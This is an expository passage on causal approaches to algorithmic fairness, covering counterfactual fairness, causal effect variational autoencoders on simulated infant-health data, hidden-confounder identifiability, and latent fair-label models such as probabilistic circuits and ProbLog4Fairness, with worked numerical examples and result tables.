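Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, found that counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people of equal ability. They assume that ability is independent of group, that it can be determined from the recorded features, and that luck is drawn afresh in the counterfactual world. Parity among people of equal ability is stricter than overall parity, because a model could favour men among the more able and women among the less able and still satisfy overall parity.

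Their method adjusts the predictions of an already trained model. It finds a student's rank among students of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions that each group has at that rank. For example, the model might predict 62 for women and 66 for men of the same ability at the 70th percentile. If the groups are equally large, both the woman and the man at that rank get 64. The remaining difficulty is measuring ability, which Generali Lince and colleagues take as known.

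### Policies that are worse for everyone

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that has only their race and test scores, to see what would happen if colleges followed these criteria. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and scores. For each causal criterion they tested, they found another policy that would produce more graduates and a more diverse class. They also proved that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, leads to policies that are worse in both respects than some alternative.

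In a simulation of college admissions, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their scores. Suppose white applicants with high scores have the best chance of admission, 90%. Fairness requires that they would also have had a 90% chance, on average, if they had been Black. Some of them would then have scored high and others low. Since no one has a chance above 90%, the average can be 90% only if Black applicants with high and low scores all have a 90% chance. White applicants with low scores must then have a 90% chance too, because they would have had one if they had been Black, whatever their scores. Everyone ends up with the same chance, and the college has to lower it until the number admitted matches the number of places.

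If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it could select on age but still not on scores.

The proof assumes that a person with one score could have had any other score in the counterfactual world. It doesn't apply if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. In the example with the 4-point penalty, a college can admit applicants with A = 0 who score above 155 and applicants with A = 1 who score above 151. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. A college could also avoid the lottery if its records showed some quality that race doesn't affect, as Generali Lince and colleagues assume. So whether counterfactual fairness gives a sensible admissions policy or a lottery depends on assumptions about individuals that the data can't confirm.

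Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather choose the outcomes they want and design a policy to achieve them. In their example, the best policies set a separate cutoff for each group. However, "everyone" in "worse for everyone" includes only people who value graduation and have a neutral or positive view of diversity, and the claim is based on graduations in the world as it is. Someone who thinks disadvantaged students fail to graduate for unfair reasons may want to give graduation less weight.

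Silva himself points out that a student who faced obstacles before law school will probably face them again afterwards, and that a fair prediction doesn't remove them. He suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and a counterfactually fair one to rank the rest. He also wants institutions to take on more of the burden when someone fails, for example by helping struggling students transfer to another programme or by using public funds to cover part of the risk on a loan.

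## Infant health data and a causal model with hidden variables

The law-school models predict how well a student will do. A clinic deciding which newborns should get extra care instead needs to know how much better each child would do with the care than without it. Its records show only the outcome of the treatment each child got. Discrimination may also have distorted those records by influencing both who got treatment and how children did afterwards.

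*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) presents a causal model for records like these and tests it on data about premature infants. The model uses neural networks to infer information missing from the records.

### Hidden confounders and proxies

Suppose heavier newborns were more likely to get extra care and would have scored higher on later tests anyway, but the files don't record birth weight. Birth weight is then a hidden confounder. To put numbers on this, let Z be birth weight, T the amount of care and Y the test score, with

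T = Z + noise

Y = T + Z + noise.

Z and each noise term have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An extra unit of care raises a child's score by 1. But simply comparing children who got more care with children who got less gives a difference of 1.5 per unit, because those who got more care were also heavier.

Files often contain proxies for missing variables. Suppose head size (X₁) and length of pregnancy (X₂) each equal Z plus noise with a variance of 1. Comparing children who are alike in both gives 1.25, which is closer but still wrong, because two such children can differ in weight.

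A better method uses the way the two proxies vary together. Each has a variance of 2, but their covariance is only 1, so half the variation in each must be noise. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, build on work by Kuroki and Pearl to derive a formula for this case:

effect = [Cov(T, Y) Cov(X₁, X₂) − Cov(X₂, Y) Cov(X₁, T)] / [Var(T) Cov(X₁, X₂) − Cov(X₁, T) Cov(X₂, T)]

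Here it comes to (3 × 1 − 2 × 1) / (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 1, which is correct.

| Method | Estimated effect of care |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.5 |
| Comparing children with the same head size | 1.33 |
| Comparing children alike in head size and length of pregnancy | 1.25 |
| Using both proxies to work out the influence of birth weight | 1 |

This method fails with head size alone, because the data don't show how noisy head size is. If its noise has a variance of 1, the effect of care is 1. If the variance is 4/3, the same records are consistent with care having no effect and birth weight alone determining the score. Any effect from 0 to 1.33 fits equally well, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help, as with the two firms that had identical hiring records.

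### The causal graph

Formulas like this exist only for simple cases. Real datasets may have dozens of proxies, and nobody knows whether the hidden confounder is one quantity or several. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed the causal effect variational autoencoder, which learns the hidden confounders and their effects together. Madras and colleagues added the sensitive attribute to this model as a second, observed confounder.

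The graph has five variables: the sensitive attribute A, the treatment T, the outcome Y, the other recorded features X, and the latent variable Z.

Z = f_Z(ε_Z)

A = f_A(ε_A)

X = f_X(Z, A, ε_X)

T = f_T(Z, A, ε_T)

Y = f_Y(Z, A, T, ε_Y)

Each ε stands for chance. Z and A both influence the features X, the treatment T and the outcome Y, and T also influences Y. Madras and colleagues illustrate this with predictive policing, citing Lum and Isaac's work on drug arrests. In their example, A is the majority race of a neighbourhood, T is whether police patrol it on a given day, Y is the number of arrests and X is a set of statistics about the area.

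Z stands for everything apart from A that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the experiment, Z is a list of ten numbers, which need not correspond to any named quantities. The graph also makes Z independent of A, like knowledge in the law-school model. If wealth depends on race, Z contains only the part of wealth that doesn't, and the networks combine Z with A to represent wealth as a whole.

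The model estimates three effects for each person. The effect of T on Y shows which treatment to choose. The effect of A on T measures bias in past decisions, and the effect of A on Y measures bias in whatever produced the outcomes.

### How the autoencoder learns

An autoencoder compresses a record into a short code and then tries to rebuild the record from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the code is a range of likely values instead of a single value. Training the fair version works like this:

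1. A network called the encoder takes a child's features and race, and gives a mean and a spread for each of the ten numbers in Z.
2. The computer draws a value of Z from that range.
3. Other networks, together called the decoder, use Z and A to rebuild the features and predict the treatment. They use Z, A and T to predict the outcome.
4. The computer calculates a score. It is higher when the decoder gave a high probability to what really happened to the child, and lower when the encoder's range for Z is far from a standard bell curve.
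5. The computer adjusts all the networks slightly to raise the score, and repeats the process with other children.

Written out, the quantity to maximise is the sum over all children of

E[log p(x | z, a) + log p(t | z, a) + log p(y | z, a, t)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)).

E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The three terms inside the brackets measure how well the decoder rebuilds the features, the treatment and the outcome. The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder when q differs from the bell curve p(z). Without that penalty, the encoder could give every child a unique code and the decoder could memorise the data.

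The developer hopes Z will come to resemble the real confounders, because the same Z has to help explain the features, the treatment and the outcome. To estimate the effect of care on one child, the developer infers Z from the child's record, runs the outcome network with T = 1 and again with T = 0, and subtracts the second result from the first. To estimate the effect of race, the developer switches A instead and lets the predicted treatment change with it. The decoder has a separate branch for each combination of race and treatment, so an effect can differ between groups.

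### What has to hold for the estimates to be right

Madras and colleagues prove that all three effects are identifiable if the model recovers the full joint distribution of Z, A, X, T and Y. For treatment, the calculation is

P(Y | do(T = 1), X, A) = ∫ P(Y | T = 1, X, A, Z) P(Z | X, A) dZ,

where do(T = 1) means giving the treatment regardless of what would have happened otherwise. In words, one finds the outcome of treatment for each possible value of Z and averages these outcomes according to how likely each value is for that child.

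The proof is short because it assumes that the joint distribution can be recovered. The files contain only A, X, T and Y, so recovering it means reconstructing a variable nobody recorded. This requires an informative proxy for every hidden confounder. If the parents' enthusiasm influenced both who got care and how well the children did, and nothing on file reflects enthusiasm, the estimates can be wrong. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a developer might make unfair inferences without realising it, since the condition is hard to test. They advise collecting more proxies.

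Louizos and colleagues list some cases in which recovery is possible, such as having three independent measurements of the confounder. But they concede that there is little theory on when variational autoencoders find the true model, and that training may not reach the best solution even when the networks could represent it. They also say their method doesn't deal with selection bias.

### The infant-health experiment

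The data came from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American trial that gave some premature, low-birth-weight babies intensive child care and home visits. The trial assigned this care at random, so Madras and colleagues had to add the bias. They kept the real features of the children and mothers, used the mother's race (white or non-white) as A, hid birth weight, and then simulated treatments and outcomes.

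For a child of average birth weight, the chance of treatment was 70% in one racial group and 40% in the other. Heavier babies had a somewhat higher chance in both groups. The researchers added 6 points to the outcome of every child in the group with the lower chance of treatment, treated or not. Because the outcomes were simulated, the researchers knew how each child would have done with or without treatment, and as a member of either racial group.

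They ran each model 500 times. To make the task harder, they also removed head size, the feature most closely correlated with birth weight, and then the number of weeks the baby was born early, the second most closely correlated. The table compares a plain neural network, a causal autoencoder that treats race as one more feature, and the better of two versions of the fair autoencoder. Lower figures are better throughout.

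| Measure and number of features removed | Plain network | Causal, race as a feature | Causal, race as a confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in effect of race on outcome: 0 | 3.28 | 3.04 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
| Error in effect of treatment on outcome: 0 | 4.51 | 3.80 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 4.05 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 6.03 | 5.46 | 5.39 |
| Policy regret: 0 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
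| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy gap: 0 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

Each error is the root mean squared difference between the children's estimated and simulated effects. Regret is the average number of points lost by following the model's choice of treatment instead of the best one. The accuracy gap is the difference between the racial groups in how often the model picks the best treatment, so a gap of 0.030 is three percentage points.

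With all the proxies in place, allowing for a hidden confounder reduced the error in the estimated effect of treatment from 4.51 to about 3.8. Making race a confounder hardly changed that error but improved the estimates of the effect of race. Over 500 runs, these improvements were real but modest. Race directly added exactly 6 points for every child, and the best model's typical error in estimating that effect was still 2.78.

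Losing good proxies hurt every model. The fair model's regret almost tripled, from 0.19 to 0.55, when both features were removed. With one removed, the causal model that treated race as a feature did slightly worse than the plain network at estimating the effect of race. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed the features before simulating the outcomes, so the outcomes depended on different features each time. This may be why a few figures improve when head size is removed.

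The experiment also measured errors in estimating the effect of race on treatment, but these hardly distinguish the models. They ranged from 0.659 to 0.681 with all the proxies in place. The simulation drew each child's treatment at random under each race, so even estimates based on the exact probabilities would have had an error of about 0.66.

### Learning from a biased outcome

The simulation leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing a treatment when bias in the outcome affects which one is best. For example, a child might score 20 without care and 24 with it, but 26 and 30 if the child had belonged to the other group. Care adds 4 points either way, so the bias doesn't affect which treatment is best. The policy results therefore show only that the model works fairly well on records in which race affected who was treated.

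In the policing example, suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but a patrol leads to 10 arrests in the Black one and 5 in the white one, where officers let more people off with a warning. Even if the model estimates both effects perfectly, a policy that maximises arrests would send the patrol to the Black neighbourhood every time.

Madras and colleagues suggest but didn't test ways to use their estimates against this. One is to assess everyone as if they had the same value of A, which satisfies counterfactual fairness. With A set to white, a patrol would lead to 5 arrests in either place. Another is path-specific fairness, which removes only the unfair effects of A.

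Someone still has to choose which effects to remove, and this model limits the choice. Suppose instead that 2 of the 5 extra arrests happen because discrimination left more people in the Black neighbourhood unemployed and some turned to robbery, while the other 3 reflect unequal warnings. The model can't remove the 3 arrests due to unequal warnings and keep the 2 for robbery, because its graph uses one arrow to represent all the effects of race on arrests that don't go through patrols.

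Another option is to treat the real outcome, the number of crimes, as hidden. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) gives conditions under which researchers can identify an effect on a hidden outcome from biased proxies. It uses three proxies, and the conditions restrict how they may be related to each other once the true outcome is fixed. Arrests, emergency calls and victim surveys may not meet these conditions. Patrols could change how willing people are to call the police, and arrests and calls would then be related for reasons other than crime.

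### When the autoencoder finds the wrong effect

Rissanen and Marttinen examined whether the original causal effect autoencoder finds the right effect when it has plenty of data. They argue that, strictly speaking, the premise of its theorem can't be met, because different hidden variables can produce the same records. So they asked only whether the estimated effect approaches the true one as the sample grows, whatever Z represents.

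It did in the simplest case, which resembles the birth-weight example with two proxies. They proved that a linear version with one hidden number gives the correct effect at its best solution, and larger networks with ten hidden numbers also seemed to converge. But a linear version with two hidden numbers sometimes gave the wrong effect while scoring almost as well on the training objective as a version with the right one, so a developer could not have used the score to tell them apart.

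The autoencoder did less well in the other tests. When the true confounder was a yes-or-no variable, it came reasonably close to the true effect but never converged on it, because it assumed the confounder followed a bell curve. Switching to a yes-or-no latent variable could fix this, although training sometimes got stuck. To make that switch, the developer would have to know in advance what kind of variable the confounder was, which Louizos and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

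Duplicated proxies caused a more serious failure. If the file lists head size and length of pregnancy twice each, rebuilding the features counts twice as much in the objective, so the model can raise its score by storing the proxies themselves in Z, including their noise. It then does no better than comparing children with the same proxies, and in the birth-weight example its estimate would approach 1.25. Real files rarely contain exact copies, but many of their features are strongly related for reasons other than the confounder.

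Halving the weight on rebuilding the features solved the problem in Rissanen and Marttinen's simulation. When they reduced the weight much further, the model stopped using the proxies and gave the unadjusted estimate, which would be 1.5 in the example. With real data, nobody knows the right weight.

They also ran a test on the infant-health data, in which they hid one feature, simulated treatments and outcomes from it, and used another autoencoder to generate records for more children than the 747 in the data. As the sample grew, the estimate converged to the value one gets by adjusting for the proxies directly, not to the true effect, and no single weight reliably corrected it. In a test with images of handwritten digits as proxies, a weight of 0.05 on the images gave almost exactly the right effect, but 0.1 and 0.01 didn't.

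These results concern the original autoencoder. Madras and colleagues' version has a further weakness because its encoder takes only X and A as inputs, while the original also uses T and Y. They found this simpler and saw no large change in performance. But a child's treatment and score also carry information about birth weight. Without them, Z can contain no information about birth weight beyond what is already in the proxies, so the outcome network adjusts for a noisy summary of the proxies. In the birth-weight example, a linear model built this way would estimate the effect of care at 1.25 or higher, however much data it had.

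This is consistent with the infant-health results, in which the fair model usually did better than its rivals. Adjusting for proxies is better than not adjusting. But the estimates may still have a bias that more data won't remove, and an experiment at one sample size can't detect such a bias.

*Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder with Uniform Treatment* (2021) reports that the original method is also less effective at estimating average effects when far more people got one treatment than the other. Discrimination in who gets treated can easily create that imbalance.

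### Replies and repairs

Supporters of these models mostly accept the criticism of the theory but defend the models' practical value. Louizos and colleagues wrote in 2017 that strong results in many fields made up for the lack of guarantees. Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, argue that exact methods often can't handle large datasets with hidden confounders, so an approximation may be worth using. They recommend checking each case separately. Rissanen and Marttinen say they don't want to discourage such research.

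That defence is weaker because failures aren't easy to notice. Wu and Fukumizu (2021) point out in *β-Intact-VAE* that a model that isn't identifiable can fit the data perfectly and still give the wrong effect. A bank may miss such an error because it rarely learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Wu and Fukumizu tried to repair the theory by designing an autoencoder whose latent variable the data do determine, up to a simple rescaling. It is meant to recover a summary of whatever predicts the outcome, which is enough to estimate effects even if the true confounders remain unknown. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) reports good results with hidden confounders too. But its proof that the method finds the right effect applies only when all the confounders are observed, so it doesn't cover the hidden confounders that Louizos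 and colleagues set out to handle.

### Later fair autoencoders

Madras and colleagues assume that the hidden variable Z is independent of race, A, so their model treats anything correlated with race as an effect of race. If non-white mothers in a study were younger on average only because of how one hospital recruited them, the model would treat their age as an effect of race. Their test may have had this problem, since birth weight and race came from real records and were probably correlated.

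*Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) splits the latent variable in two. One part is independent of the sensitive attribute and helps determine the features that the attribute influences. The other part helps determine the remaining features and may be correlated with the attribute. For example, if a woman went to a girls' school, changing her sex in the model should change her school but not her year of birth. A developer has to decide beforehand which features the attribute influences.

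Kim and colleagues tested their model on the Adult census data by estimating how much being a man raises the chance of a high income. The estimate was 19.4 percentage points from the records, 18.3 from their model and 9.5 from the original causal effect autoencoder. They attribute the low figure to information about sex leaking into the latent variable, so that switching a person's sex leaves some of its influence in place. However, the target of 19.4 points comes from the same records, and no experiment could confirm it. Their proof also makes the usual assumption that the model has recovered the joint distribution.

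Helwegen and colleagues developed FairTrade, a method that addresses which effects to remove. Someone draws the causal graph, an autoencoder estimates the relationships in it, and a second model makes predictions using only information from causal paths considered fair. In a simulation based on the infant data, the researchers could remove the direct effect of the sensitive attribute while keeping the effect of treatment. They also applied the method to records used to detect unlawful welfare claims.

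FairTrade needs a correct graph, a good enough representation of every hidden confounder, and unfair routes whose effects are identifiable. The last condition can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose ethnicity influences where people live, and their neighbourhood influences findings of fraud both directly and through their past record. The method can't remove one route and keep the other, because both include the step from ethnicity to neighbourhood.

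More recent methods still depend on inferring hidden variables. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) uses an autoencoder to build features for counterfactually fair predictions. Generali Lince and colleagues treat ability as known in their method for adjusting predictions, but in practice they estimate it with either Kusner and colleagues' causal model or a variational autoencoder.

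### New conditions for identifying effects

Work from 2025 and 2026 has clarified what can replace the assumption that the model recovers everything. One option is to know how noisy a proxy is. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, 2026) prove that one proxy is enough to identify a causal effect if the process that produced the proxy from the confounder is known and loses no essential information. One of their simulations uses the same equations as the birth-weight example with head size as the only proxy. If a doctor knew that the noise in head size had a variance of 1, only the correct effect of 1 would fit the records.

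Their method, SPICE-Net, came close to the results of measuring the confounder itself. The causal effect autoencoder generally had larger errors, especially when the data weren't normally distributed or the confounder had several dimensions. SPICE-Net had an advantage because it was given the distribution of the noise. Knowing that distribution is realistic for American census data, because the Census Bureau adds random noise with a known distribution to protect privacy. It is much less realistic for school grades used as a measure of ability. A version of SPICE-Net that estimates the amount of noise from the data has no guarantee.

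Proximal causal inference requires two kinds of proxy instead. According to *ProximalFM* (2026), one kind may influence the treatment but must have no separate connection with the outcome, and the other may influence the outcome but must have no separate connection with the treatment. A nurse's referral score might be the first kind, and a baby's length at birth the second. Together, the proxies must also reflect every way the hidden confounder varies. A developer can't check these conditions from the records alone, but a doctor or a teacher could at least argue about whether a given proxy meets them.

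The shape of the noise can also help identify the effect. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) proves that a single proxy is almost always enough, even with several hidden confounders, if all the relationships are linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. In the birth-weight example, the only information was averages and covariances, which allowed any effect between 0 and 1.33. Skewed noise leaves further patterns in the data that can rule out the wrong values.

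Autoencoders do better when the data have a helpful structure, such as groups whose members share a hidden variable. Suk and Li (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Multilevel Studies with Unmeasured Cluster-Level Covariates*, consider pupils in many schools, where something unrecorded about a school, such as its funding, affects both who takes an advanced maths course and how well they do. They first remove the part of enrolment and results that the recorded features explain. If the pupils at one school still have unusually high enrolment and results, they probably share a hidden cause, and an autoencoder can infer it from their combined data. In simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. The method wouldn't help with a confounder that varies from pupil to pupil, such as motivation.

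Most of these results concern average effects, or effects for people with the same recorded features. Plečko and Bareinboim's warning about effects on a single individual still applies. *CEPAE* (2026) cites a proof by Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman that data can't generally identify what would have happened to an individual when the hidden variables have several dimensions, even if the causal graph is correct and there are no hidden confounders. *CEPAE* adds that small errors may be tolerable in practice.

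## Models that treat the fair decision as a hidden label

The infant-health models inferred hidden causes, such as birth weight. A related group of models infers a hidden fair label F for each person, which is the decision they would have received without discrimination. These models treat the recorded label Y as a distorted copy of F, with an error rate that depends on the person's group.

Four flip probabilities, P(Y | F, A), describe the distortion for yes-or-no labels. The exam data provide real examples of this distortion because each student has both an exam result and a label based on volunteers' guesses.

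| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam but labelled as failing | 15% | 30% |
| Failed the exam but labelled as passing | 25% | 9% |

Suppose a model gives someone a chance h of having a positive fair label. For that person's group, let n be the chance that a positive label becomes negative and m the chance that a negative one becomes positive. The chance of a positive record is then

P(Y = 1) = h(1 − n) + (1 − h)m.

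A boy with an 80% chance of passing the exam has a 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 58% chance of a passing label. A developer who knows n and m can work backwards from 58% to 80%, but developers rarely know them.

### Assuming that fair decisions don't depend on group

Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, try to learn the flip probabilities from the records by making two assumptions. They assume that F is independent of the sensitive attribute, so equal shares of men and women deserve a positive decision. They also assume that, among people in the same group with the same fair label, the recorded label doesn't depend on any other feature.

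The assumption about features ties the hidden label F to the data by requiring F to account for the whole connection between features and decisions within each group. Without it, a model could explain every pattern in the records by linking sex, features and hiring directly, even if F were assigned at random.

Choi and colleagues compute the probabilities with a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. The circuit has four branches at the top, one for each combination of group and fair label. Each branch multiplies the share of people in that combination by the probabilities of the recorded label and the features given that combination. The circuit sets the share to the group's proportion of the population times the overall rate of that fair label, which makes the fair label independent of group.

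Take the firm with unfair managers from the first section. Half the applicants are women, half of each sex are qualified, and the managers rejected 40% of the qualified women. Strong school results belong to 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. For a rejected woman with strong results, the two relevant branches give

qualified: 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08

unqualified: 0.25 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.05.

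Her chance of being qualified is therefore 0.08/0.13, or about 62%. The answer is exact, and computing it takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

Exact calculation matters because a fairness guarantee holds only for the population that the model describes. Suppose a classifier gives women a score of 0.8 if they have a certain feature and 0.3 if they don't, and gives men 0.7 or 0.4 on the same basis. In a model where half of each group has the feature, both groups average 0.55 and the classifier seems fair. But if the true shares are 70% of women and 40% of men, the actual averages are 0.65 and 0.52.

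Since nobody recorded F, the circuit learns by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps.

1. Use the current probabilities to estimate each person's fair label. For example, each rejected woman with strong results might count as 0.62 of a qualified person and 0.38 of an unqualified one.
2. Recalculate all the probabilities, including the flips, from these fractional counts.

Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, and the process stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

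### Several explanations for the same records

Even with both assumptions, the records may not be enough to determine the flip probabilities. Two explanations fit the unfair firm's records equally well, and both match the separate figures for strong and weak applicants.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men who deserved a job | 500 | 375 |
| Women who deserved a job | 500 | 375 |
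| Deserving women rejected | 200 | 75 |
| Undeserving men hired | 0 | 125 |
| Men hired, on record | 500 | 500 |
| Women hired, on record | 300 | 300 |

The difference has little effect on yes-or-no decisions here. In explanation 1, 80% of strong applicants of either sex deserve a job. In explanation 2, 75% of strong men and 60% of strong women deserve one. Either way, a model that accepts anyone with a better than even chance of deserving one would accept the strong applicants and reject the weak ones.

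At the firm with fair managers, however, both explanations are wrong. The records are the same, but only 300 women are qualified. The model would still conclude that the managers had favoured men, because its assumption of equal merit leaves no other way to explain the gap. The developer assumes that F and sex are independent, and a good fit to the data is no evidence for that assumption.

Swapping "deserving" and "undeserving" and adjusting the flip probabilities to match gives a model that fits exactly as well but makes the opposite decisions. Choi and colleagues therefore start training from the assumption that the recorded labels are right. When they started from random values instead, some runs reversed the fair labels, but only in the majority group. The fit to new data was almost identical on average, so a developer couldn't have relied on it to spot the mistake.

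### Tests of the circuit

Choi and colleagues first tested the circuit on synthetic data with known fair labels. Deserving people got a positive record 80% of the time in the minority and 90% in the majority. For undeserving people, the figures were 10% and 40%. From the suggested starting point, the circuit recovered flip probabilities very close to these. It predicted the fair labels about 17 percentage points more accurately than a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. But they had generated the data with a circuit that obeyed both assumptions, so the test shows how well the circuit performs when those assumptions are true.

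They also used standard datasets, where only the recorded labels are available. In the table, the gap is the difference between groups in the average predicted probability. Calders and Verwer's 2010 naive Bayes model also has a hidden fair label, but it treats the features as unrelated to each other once the label and group are known.

| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap |
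|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with hidden label | 88.1% | 0.009 | 82.2% | 0.028 |
| Circuit without hidden label | 87.7% | 0.024 | 83.1% | 0.084 |
| Naive Bayes with hidden label | 88.1% | 0.036 | 63.4% | 0.132 |
| Constraints during training | 88.2% | 0.011 | 82.1% | 0.019 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 88.2% | 0.049 | 80.3% | 0.007 |

Adding the hidden label to the circuit narrowed the gap, but an ordinary constraint did about as well on both datasets. Results on a third dataset, German credit, were too noisy to rank the methods. Choi and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that the inferred fair label, F, still resembles the recorded one. High accuracy is a useful check that F hasn't become irrelevant, but it can't show that F is fair.

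On the Adult dataset, for example, the circuit inferred that about 60% of women with a positive fair label had a negative recorded label. But the recorded labels are incomes from a census, and it's hard to believe that the census understated the pay of most high-earning women. The 60% comes from assuming that equal shares of men and women should have high incomes. One could read it as a measure of historical bias, but not as a rate of labelling errors.

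### Writing the suspected bias as a program

Rik Adriaensen, Lucas Van Praet and colleagues first released *ProbLog4Fairness* in November 2025. In their approach, the developer supplies the flip probabilities, writing them in ProbLog, a programming language that can assign probabilities to facts and rules. A simple program for loans has three parts.

1. A neural network estimates each applicant's chance of being able to repay.
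2. Applicants from poor neighbourhoods have a 21% chance of meeting with prejudice.
3. An applicant gets a loan if they can repay and don't meet with prejudice.

In ProbLog, the second part is a single line: `0.21 :: neg_bias(X) :- poor_neighborhood(X).`

Suppose the network gives an applicant from a poor neighbourhood a 0.70 chance of being able to repay. The program turns this into a 0.70 × 0.79 = 0.553 chance of a recorded loan. Training compares 0.553, not 0.70, with the bank's decision. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the bank's actual decision, so it is 0.59 if the bank made the loan and 0.81 if it refused.

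The computer then works back through the program to calculate how changing the network's estimate would change the loss. After a refusal, ordinary training would push the estimate down with a strength of 1/(1 − 0.70) = 3.3, but with the program the strength is 0.79/(1 − 0.553) = 1.8, because prejudice might explain the refusal. A recorded loan pushes the estimate up as strongly as in ordinary training, since nobody in this program gets a loan they can't repay. If 55.3% of similar applicants got loans, the upward and downward pushes balance when the estimate is 0.70. After training, the bank can discard the program and use the network alone.

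A program can also describe measurement bias. For example, days worked over the past three years understate how stable a woman's job is if she took maternity leave. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a woman with an unstable record really has stable work. Suppose also that the network would give her a 0.8 chance of repaying if her work is stable and 0.5 if it isn't. Her corrected chance of repaying is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59.

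The same calculation can be used for historical bias, but the 30% then represents the chance that the woman's work, which really is unstable, would have been stable in a world without discrimination. The bank would be lending on the basis of that hypothetical stability, even though she would have to repay the loan while her work is unstable.

### Keeping a real difference between groups

Adriaensen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic datasets of 10,000 people, in which they controlled the kind and amount of bias. With the correct bias rates, it came close to a network trained on unbiased data in both accuracy and the gap between groups. They also tried massaging, leaving out the sensitive attribute, and adjusting finished predictions to satisfy demographic parity. These generally narrowed the gap but were less accurate on the true labels.

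The method had the clearest advantage when the groups really differed. In one test, the disadvantaged group had fewer positive labels even before the researchers added label bias. Their method removed the part of the gap that came from the added bias and kept the original difference, while the other corrections pushed the whole gap towards zero.

In a third version of the hiring example, 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women are qualified, but the managers reject a quarter of the qualified women, which again leaves 300 women hired. Demographic parity would require the firm to accept equal numbers of men and women. A program that uses a 25% flip rate for women divides their recorded rate of 30% by 0.75 and recovers the true 40%. This avoids the choice between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal", provided that someone knows the flip rate.

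Adriaensen and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong rate by fixing the true bias probability at 0.3 and varying the value in the program. Accuracy was highest at the correct value and fell only slightly for small errors.

The hiring example suggests a reason. At the original unfair firm, the managers hired 48% of strong women and 12% of weak women, and the true flip rate is 40%. A program that used any flip rate between 4% and 76% would still put strong women's chances above 50% and weak women's below it. If the applicants' true chances were closer to 50%, the program's flip rate would need to be more accurate.

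### Exam results and photographs

Adriaensen and colleagues compared methods on the exam data by F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that are correct with the share of actual passes that a model finds. Against the exam results, their method scored higher than the other corrections and produced nearly the right gap between boys and girls, but it scored lower than a network trained on those results. Against the volunteers' labels, the other corrections appeared to be better, as expected from the earlier tests on these students.

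The comparison favours their method because they had estimated the flip probabilities from the exam results, while massaging didn't use this information. The result shows that accurate information about the bias is valuable, but a developer without it shouldn't expect the same improvement.

Simpler programs did better still. One falsely assumed that no failing student had been labelled as passing, and another falsely assumed that the girls' labels were all correct. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the estimates for failing students were unreliable, since only 67 girls and 82 boys failed, or because a complicated program makes it harder for the network to learn.

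They also expect that a more detailed program would improve the results by covering other biases. The volunteers were much harsher on students who studied little, so study time is an obvious condition to add. But each new condition splits the students into smaller groups, which makes the flip probabilities harder to estimate.

Another test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "mouth slightly open". The original labels for open mouths contain many errors, and other researchers had produced a cleaner set. The errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and to whether the picture was blurry.

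| Training | F1 score on the cleaner labels, approximate |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no correction | 0.86 |
| Correction for one of the three attributes | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Correction for all three | 0.92 |
| Cleaner labels | 0.95 |

The full program passed the network's prediction through three sets of flips in turn, one for each attribute, and recovered about two-thirds of the shortfall. An open mouth is not a realistic basis for discrimination, but the test shows that the method can work on images and that correcting for one attribute may leave much of the error in place.

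### Where the bias rates come from

A developer can't let the computer learn the rates together with the classifier instead of supplying them, because different combinations of the two can give the same prediction. In the loan program, a 0.70 chance of repaying with 21% prejudice gives a prediction of 0.553, as does a 0.79 chance with 30% prejudice or a 0.553 chance with none. Adriaensen and colleagues say that the best classifier is not identifiable in this setting and that some of the equally good solutions may be biased. Their method doesn't cover this setting.

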